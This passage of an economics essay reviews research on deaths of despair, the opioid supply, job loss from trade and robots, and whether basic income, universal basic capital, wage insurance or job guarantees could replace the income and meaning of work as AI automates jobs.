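They also doubt that poverty or recessions are the main cause. Black Americans were poorer on average than white Americans, yet their death rates from drugs and alcohol fell until 2013, when the powerful opioid fentanyl spread through the street drug supply. The economist Jonathan Skinner, in another comment on the paper, cites research that found no correlation between regional changes in income or unemployment from 1993 to 2017 and changes in death rates.

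That result is awkward for Case and Deaton as well, because one would expect deaths to rise most where the economy weakened most. They answer that the harm builds up slowly, so a death in 2017 may stem from a job that disappeared in the 1980s. They may be right, but a theory that allows for such long and variable delays is hard to test.

### Why the United States fared worse

Other rich countries faced the same technology and foreign competition without a comparable rise in these deaths, so lost jobs alone can't explain the American increase. Case and Deaton put much of the blame on American health insurance, which most people get through an employer. Case gives the example of a worker who is worth $35,000 a year to a firm. The firm will not spend more than that on wages and insurance together, so when premiums rise it must hold down pay, contract the work out or eliminate the job. Premiums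 add proportionally far more to the cost of employing a cleaner than to the cost of employing an executive. They also make automation more attractive, since a firm doesn't have to buy health insurance for software.

Case told Frueh that the United States would save about $1 trillion a year, or over $8,300 per household, if it spent at other countries' levels on health care. European countries also have larger welfare systems, which they built partly to protect workers from foreign competition, and some train young people for skilled work through apprenticeships. Finally, American drug companies promoted opioid painkillers aggressively to doctors while playing down the risk of addiction.

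### Layoffs, trade and robots

Several studies test parts of this explanation. Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter (2009) matched the earnings records of Pennsylvania workers with death records. They studied long-serving men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs, where poor health is less likely to be the reason for dismissal. The men's death rate rose sharply in the year after the layoff and was still higher than expected two decades later. This is the most direct evidence that losing a job can shorten a life, although it concerns men who had held good jobs for years.

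Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson (2019) tested whether losing factory work reduces marriage by comparing areas more and less exposed to Chinese imports. Where imports reduced young men's earnings relative to young women's, fewer people married and a larger share of mothers were single. More young men also died early. So the loss of factory work reduced marriage, as Case and Deaton suppose, partly because it lowered men's earnings relative to women's.

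Justin Pierce and Peter Schott (2020) studied the effects of a 2000 change in American trade policy that removed the threat of sudden tariff increases on Chinese goods. Counties whose industries the threat had protected most lost more manufacturing jobs afterward. They also had more deaths from suicide and related causes, mainly among white people, especially white men, who held a large share of the factory jobs.

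Rourke O'Brien and co-authors (2022) studied industrial robots, so their study is the closest of the four to AI automation. They compared areas by how many robots local industries adopted between 1993 and 2007, and found that automation raised death rates among men and women aged 45 to 54, partly through overdoses and suicides. The effect on middle-aged men was weaker in states with more generous safety nets, which supports Case and Deaton's explanation of why Europe did better.

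All four studies measure how much worse one group or place did than another. They support the claim that losing work can kill people, but they do not show that job loss caused most of the national increase in deaths.

### The drug supply

Several economists think the national increase has a simpler cause. Christopher Ruhm compared American counties and concluded that economic decline explains only a small part of the rise in drug deaths, while changes in the drugs available explain much more. Janet Currie and Hannes Schwandt also blame marketing and careless prescribing for the opioid epidemic.

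The introduction of the painkiller OxyContin in 1996 provides a good test. A few states required doctors to use special triplicate forms when prescribing such drugs, and the manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, marketed OxyContin less there. Abby Alpert and co-authors found that overdose deaths then grew much more slowly in those states than elsewhere. Local job markets probably don't explain the difference, since there is little reason they would have varied with a prescribing rule. Three of these states, California, Illinois and New York, are also among the five where Skinner found the largest falls in death rates among middle-aged non-graduates between 1992 and 2017.

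The timing also favors the drug-supply explanation. Wages for men without a degree had been falling for more than 15 years before deaths of despair began their long rise in the 1990s.

But in Case and Deaton's figures, drugs caused only three-quarters of the increase in deaths of despair among non-graduates between 1992 and 2019. Suicide and alcohol caused the rest, while deaths from those two causes fell slightly among graduates. Case adds that suicide and alcohol deaths also began to rise among Black and Hispanic Americans around 2013, which suggests to her that fentanyl was not the only cause of rising deaths.

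Graduates could get the same drugs, yet far fewer of them died. Non-graduates report more pain, so they may have received more prescriptions, but a dangerous drug probably does the most damage among people whose lives are already going badly. If so, job loss helps explain who died, and the drug supply explains the number and timing of the deaths.

Recent figures fit that division. Overdose deaths peaked at 112,418 in the year to August 2023 and fell to an estimated 66,937 in the year to April 2026 (Dasgupta 2026, *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths*). A 40% drop in less than three years is far too fast for stronger families or communities to have caused it. Job prospects for less educated workers improved after the pandemic, but overdose deaths peaked during that recovery.

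The drugs themselves changed quickly. Tanz, Whitley and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in Drug Form at Overdose Death Scenes and in Fentanyl Concentrations in Urine*, tracked the amount of fentanyl in urine samples from patients in addiction treatment. From early 2023 to the third quarter of 2026, it fell by between a third and two-thirds in the Northeast, Midwest and South. In the West it fell at first, but then more than tripled from late summer 2024 to late summer 2026, as powdered fentanyl replaced weaker counterfeit pills. Overdose deaths rose in several western states from late 2024. According to CDC's *U.S. Overdose Deaths Decrease for Third Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026), deaths in 2025 rose by 10% or more in New Mexico, Arizona and Colorado, while the national total fell by almost 14%.

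Changes in the drug supply are probably not the only reason overdose deaths have fallen. Jennings (2026) notes in *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling* that officials also credit addiction treatment and wider access to naloxone, a medicine that reverses overdoses, but have not estimated how much each contributed. Naloxone can save a person's life without changing why they took the drug, so fewer deaths do not necessarily mean less despair. The overdose death rate is still about three times its 1999 level. Suicide and alcohol deaths are a better test of Case and Deaton's theory because they depend much less on what dealers sell.

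### From factories to AI

The "China shock" is economists' name for the damage that Chinese imports did to American manufacturing areas, mostly in the 2000s. Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that wages and labor force participation in the most exposed areas stayed low for at least a decade, which overturned the assumption that displaced workers would soon find other work.

Autor nevertheless said on the *Possible* podcast (2025) that AI "will not be, in any sense, a repeat of the China trade shock." Chinese competition was purely bad for American manufacturers, because a rival was suddenly charging much less than they could, whereas AI can make firms more productive.

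The difference matters a great deal to firms but may matter less to their workers. Industrial robots also made firms more productive, yet O'Brien and co-authors found that more people died where firms installed them. According to a summary by the MIT Stone Center, which he co-directs, Autor thinks AI's appeal to business could make it more disruptive for workers.

The location of the jobs AI affects gives more reason for hope. Adam Ozimek, an economist at the think tank Economic Innovation Group (EIG), pointed out on an EIG podcast (2026) that the China shock hit workers with little education who were concentrated in places where few people had degrees. When a factory closed in such a town, shops lost customers and churches lost members. AI particularly affects office work, which is spread across many cities. A laid-off analyst in Chicago is more likely than a factory worker in one of those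 towns to have another employer nearby, unless AI reduces demand for analysts everywhere at once.

The speed of job losses may matter as much as where they happen. In Issues in Science and Technology's *How Is AI Shaping the Future of Work?*, Autor said that rapid changes in the labor market leave lasting scars because people seldom move between very different occupations in mid-career. Their children may train for the new work, but that doesn't help the parents. AI can spread faster than factories can move abroad, though so far there is little sign of job loss on the scale of the China shock. The low unemployment rate of late 2026 is only partly reassuring because it excludes people who have stopped looking for work, the group Case worries about most.

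AI also threatens the jobs of graduates, who largely escaped the rise in deaths of despair. Case regards a degree mainly as a marker of a person's economic situation. If she is right, graduates were safer largely because they had better jobs and more stable lives as a result, and they could lose that protection if AI took those jobs. But they would still have more savings than most factory workers had, and opioids are harder to get from a doctor than they were in 2000.

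The contrast with Europe suggests that policy could also change the outcome. But the obvious policy, replacing lost wages, may not be enough. In *David Autor on the Scars That Money Can't Heal*, Autor discussed with Mounk why a check cannot compensate workers for lost dignity. The studies of layoffs, trade and robots can't show whether replacing wages would be enough, because the people in them lost their pay along with their work.

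## Would income without work be enough?

Suppose machines produced plenty and everyone received a basic income, a regular payment that does not depend on working. People who lost their jobs would keep their spending power, unlike the laid-off workers in those studies. Autor, Acemoglu and Johnson would still worry about what people would do with their lives and whether the payments would last.

### Wages when machines can do all essential work

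In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, an economist who has often written with Acemoglu, works out what would happen to pay under AGI. He assumes that AGI can do all economically valuable work given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. Some work, probably including energy production, is a bottleneck, meaning the economy can't keep growing without more of it. In his model, machines eventually take over all the bottleneck work, and people may keep some of the rest.

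Wages in this model settle at the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the computers needed to replace one person could produce $40,000 of output a year in another use. Nobody would pay a person more than $40,000 a year for that work. A hundred such workers would earn $4 million, or 40% of income in an economy that produces $10 million. If more computers raise output to $400 million, the workers' share falls to 1%, although nobody's pay has been cut. Restrepo concludes that labor's share of income tends toward zero. Wages could end up higher or lower than today's, depending on how much computing power it takes to copy what a person does.

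In Autor and Thompson's harsher scenario, human expertise becomes worthless. Beachfront houses and social status would still be scarce, but most people would have nothing to sell in exchange for them. Autor and Thompson are highly confident that most adults will still have recognizable jobs in 2030, but less sure about 2040 and 2050. Serious trouble could start well before labor became worthless. Autor told Mounk that he thinks that outcome is unlikely, but that a further 20-percentage-point drop in labor's share of income would be "pretty seismic."

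### Distribution, identity and democracy

Autor made his fullest case for work in his interview with Issues in Science and Technology, where he called the labor market "the most important social institution." One reason is that income from labor is spread far more evenly than income from capital, because in a country without slavery people own only their own labor. Work also gives people identity, structure, status and friends.

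His third reason is political. Americans treat working-age people without jobs harshly, he said, but respect retirees because they have "earned" their support. A worker contributes to the country and makes claims on it. If a few companies produced everything, their owners might ask what gave everyone else a right to a share.

Autor finds the promise of a decent income for everyone the least believable part of a world without work. In *WALL-E*, robots do all the work while overweight people watch screens in floating armchairs. Autor calls this the good scenario, because somebody has at least solved the problem of distribution. He worries more about a world like *Mad Max*, in which a few people control the resources, and he thinks it is much more likely.

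Acemoglu's 2026 book, *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?*, ties the health of democracy to shared prosperity. His earlier paper with four co-authors, *(Successful) Democracies Breed Their Own Support*, gives some evidence for the link. Using surveys from more than 110 countries, they found that people who had lived longer under democracy supported it more strongly. Almost all of the effect came from democracies that had delivered economic growth, peace and public services. This evidence concerns prosperity rather than jobs, so a democracy that paid a generous basic income might keep its citizens' support, provided the owners of the machines kept paying for it.

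Governments funded largely by oil offer a rough comparison, because they depend less on citizens' work. In 2001, the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil wealth tends to go with less democratic government, possibly because rulers who don't need taxes can ignore taxpayers. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found no general effect of this kind. Norway stayed democratic after it discovered oil, but it already had strong institutions, and most Norwegians still work. Autor's fear is reasonable, but the evidence for it is mixed.

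### Basic income and its rivals

In *Power and Progress*, Acemoglu and Johnson object to basic income as the main answer to automation. It sends money to everyone, including people who don't need it, so it is an expensive way to strengthen the safety net. They also consider it defeatist because it accepts a society in which a small elite designs the technology and supports everyone else, when governments could be trying to create good jobs. The second objection would no longer hold if AGI left no good jobs to create.

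Autor also dislikes basic income, and he and Thompson prefer what they call universal basic capital. The government would give every newborn a stake in productive assets, which would pay dividends and carry voting rights. If AI lowered wages and raised profits, people would lose as workers but gain as owners. Because they would own the assets, their income also wouldn't depend on winning a new political majority every few years.

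The ownership stakes would have to be large, and the rules would have to stop rich buyers from quickly acquiring them. The plan would also take decades to work. A child who received shares in 2027 would turn 20 in 2047, and a 45-year-old who lost a job in the meantime would get nothing. Political decisions could still reduce people's income. Alaska invests part of its oil revenue in a public fund that pays residents a yearly dividend, and in 2016 its governor cut the payment by about half to save money. A government would find it harder to take shares that people owned individually, but it could still tax them.

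Autor favors wage insurance for workers who can find another job. It temporarily pays half the difference between a person's old wage and a lower new one. Autor and Thompson cite a study of an American program for workers displaced by trade. Eligible workers returned to work about three months sooner and earned about $18,000 more over four years, not counting the insurance payments. The program also paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits. The evidence for wage insurance is much better than the evidence for universal basic capital, but wage insurance doesn't help people whom no one wants to hire.

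### The case for letting work go

In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (2022), Anton Korinek and Megan Juelfs agree that people get more than money from a job. They doubt that this justifies preserving jobs, because people already take those benefits into account when they choose a job. People will accept less pay for a job they enjoy and demand more for one they hate. If everyone had an adequate income without working, people who valued the structure and company of work could continue, even for very low wages, while the others would stop and be happier.

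Korinek and Juelfs then conclude that as machines grew more productive and wages fell, a government that wanted to maximize total well-being would phase out work gradually, starting with the people who produce least and enjoy their jobs least. Many welfare systems do the reverse and push people with the lowest earning power to take jobs.

Korinek and Juelfs accept two reasons for subsidizing work. First, a person's work may benefit others, for example by sustaining friendships or political stability. Second, people may misjudge what work does for them, like a man who retires early and is surprised to find himself lonely. Even then, Korinek and Juelfs think it would be better in the long run to provide these benefits in other ways.

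Autor's point about democracy passes the test, because no individual considers the stability of the political system when deciding whether to quit. Case and Deaton's claim that lost jobs weaken marriages and churches passes too. But the fact that work gives people an identity is not enough by itself, since people know whether they like their jobs. Autor would have to show that they underestimate what they would lose.

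The economist Daniel Susskind questions whether work is as important to meaning as people assume. In *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023), he argues that the relationship between work and meaning varies greatly from person to person and has changed over history. In his earlier book *A World Without Work* (2020), he pointed out that some ancient Greek writers thought paid labor degrading, and that many modern employees get little meaning from their jobs.

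In the book, Susskind proposes a conditional basic income. Recipients would have to contribute to their community, but their contributions, such as caring for relatives or making art, would not need to have any market value. This would partly answer Autor, because recipients would be contributors as well as claimants. But somebody would have to decide what counts as a contribution and check that people were making it.

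### Paid work against cash alone

In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Reshmaan Hussam and co-authors separated the effects of work and pay in an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh. They randomly assigned people to receive a simple paid job for about two months, the same amount of money without work, or neither. The job improved people's psychological well-being substantially more than the cash did. When the researchers offered the workers a chance to keep working temporarily without pay, 66% were willing.

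This is the clearest evidence that work can matter apart from income, even to people who badly need the income. It is still consistent with Korinek and Juelfs, because most of the workers recognized that the job was good for them and would have chosen it. The refugees also had few other ways to fill their days, so a job probably helped them more than it would help someone with a settled home, clubs and hobbies.

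A government could offer jobs instead of cash. Ramamurti reports in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* that Americans prefer a job guarantee to a basic income as a response to job loss. An Austrian town that includes the old factory settlement of Marienthal began testing a guarantee in October 2020. It offered every long-term unemployed resident a paid job suited to their abilities, and nobody had to accept.

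Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner evaluated the program in *Employing the Unemployed of Marienthal*. They divided about 60 participants into similar pairs and randomly chose which member of each pair would start first. Those who started first had higher incomes and more financial security than those still waiting. They also had more structured days, more social contact and a stronger sense of shared purpose, but their physical health was no better. The trial was small, and because the jobs raised people's incomes, it can't show how much of the benefit came from the work itself. But it suggests that government-created jobs can provide some of the social benefits of ordinary ones.

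### Who would quit?

In *What is Work For?* (2026), Julian Jacobs, a researcher at Oxford and Google DeepMind, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United States, Britain, Denmark and India, with support from DeepMind. He asked the 7,106 who had jobs whether they would quit in return for a guaranteed income. The offers started at 60% of their current salary and rose in steps to 120%, with benefits such as health care and pensions protected.

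About 75% of respondents would quit for 100% of their salary or less, but 20% refused even 120%. The share who refused ranged from 16% in Britain to 29% in India, where the online sample was unusually urban and educated. Low earners refused about as often (21%) as high earners (22%), so attachment to work is not limited to the well paid.

Jacobs's model helps interpret the answers:

*income needed to quit = salary + (non-monetary value of the job − non-monetary value of life without it)*

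He expresses both values in money. If someone would quit only for more than 120% of their salary, the job's benefits apart from pay exceed those available outside it by more than a fifth of that salary. But the median worker, counting those who refused every offer, would leave for 80%, which in the model means giving up a fifth of their income to get out of the job. On balance, the survey supports Korinek and Juelfs for most workers and Autor for a substantial minority.

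However, people who quit a job do not necessarily give up work. Jacobs sorted workers by what they valued most in their jobs and asked how they would spend their time if they lost those jobs and received a basic income. Of those who valued status most, 55% said they would look for another job or start a business. Of those who valued the work for its own sake, 57% would volunteer or care for others. By contrast, 79% of those who worked mainly for pay would turn to leisure or travel.

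The refusals are also an imperfect measure of meaning. According to the model, people who work mainly for pay should accept 100% of their salary, yet 14% of them refused 120%. Some may have expected a raise or doubted that the payments would continue. Jacobs argues that expected raises can't explain most of the pattern, because workers under 30, who have the most raises ahead of them, demanded the least to quit. Among people who valued work for its own sake, 23% refused, and this nine-point gap is a better guide to the effect of meaning than the headline figure of one in five.

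The share of people found to work mainly for money depends on how a survey asks. Jacobs put 26% of the workers he could classify in that group, and 38% of those in the United States. But when people rated two or more motives equally, he assigned them to the one that fewer workers rated so highly, which tended to favor purpose or company over pay. Verasight's *Jobs are more livelihood than identity* (2026) asked 1,000 American adults to choose more directly. About 40% said their job was just what they did for a living, and 30% said it gave them a sense of identity. Most of the rest weren't working, so a small majority of those with jobs saw them mainly as a living.

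### When a machine could do the job

A job may also lose some of its value without disappearing. *Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026) models workers who care about producing something useful and about the difference they personally make. In this model, a machine that could do the task weakens the second source of meaning but not the first, even if nobody uses the machine.

In an example with invented numbers, a translation agency sells a translator's work for $100. Without her it could supply only a rough version worth $30, so she makes a difference of $70. Then a company demonstrates a machine whose version is worth $90, and her difference shrinks to $10. If each dollar of difference is worth 20 cents to her, the job has lost meaning worth $12 to her, and the lowest pay she would accept rises from $60 to $72.

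At her old wage, the agency made $40 on each translation. The machine would bring in $90 at a cost of $55, a profit of $35, so the agency had no reason to switch. At a wage of $72, the agency makes only $28 from her work, so it buys the machine, even though the machine is less profitable than she was before anyone knew about it. If the agency doesn't raise her pay and she has no better option, she stays and bears the loss herself.

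Gans calls this harm a meaning externality, because a developer can profit from a demonstration without compensating the workers it harms elsewhere. One could fairly object that if the translator's pride rested on the belief that no machine could match her, the demonstration only told her the truth. According to *AI Takes the Meaning First* (SmarterArticles, 2026), a summary of the model, Gans accepts that his measure of welfare counts such beliefs.

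Evidence for the effect is still indirect. SmarterArticles cites a study of 20 European countries by Milena Nikolova and co-authors, who found that workers reported less meaningful work in industries that added more robots. The average increase in robots between 2005 and 2020 was associated with a 3.5% drop in meaningfulness. That drop is small, and the study looked at robots that firms had installed, whereas the machine in Gans's argument only has to exist to have an effect.

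Jacobs's results were closer to Gans's prediction. People who thought AI was likely to replace them would quit for a smaller guaranteed income, and the relationship was stronger among those who valued the work itself or their colleagues than among those who worked mainly for pay. This could be because AI had already taken some of the meaning out of their jobs. But people who fear losing a job also have good reason to accept a guaranteed income while it is on offer, and Jacobs's data can't separate the two explanations.

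If Gans is right, volunteering may not be safe either. A retired teacher who tutors children for free also wants to make a difference, and would make less of one if an AI could tutor them better. In *Will Life Be Worth Living in a World Without Work?* (2017), the philosopher John Danaher saw good reasons to welcome the end of jobs, but similarly warned that the technology replacing them could threaten meaning if it spread beyond the economy. Activities that people enjoy for their own sake are less vulnerable. Millions of people still play chess, decades after computers began to beat the world's best players.

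### If few people worked

Some of the harm from not working may come from being the exception, since the people in all these studies live in societies where most adults work or are expected to. A person without a job has to explain why, and their friends are busy during the day.

In 2014, Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found support for this in German survey data. Long-term unemployed people became noticeably more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement, even though they had no job before or after, probably because nobody expects a retired person to work. If hardly anyone worked, that part of the harm might disappear, and studies of today's unemployed would overstate what people would lose.

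When the textile factory in the village of Marienthal closed around 1930, about three-quarters of families were left without anyone in regular work, so being jobless was normal. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel found that the villagers borrowed fewer library books and took less part in clubs and politics, despite having more free time. But the villagers were also poor, living on small benefits that eventually ran out. Nobody has run the same study in a community where few people worked and everyone was comfortably off.
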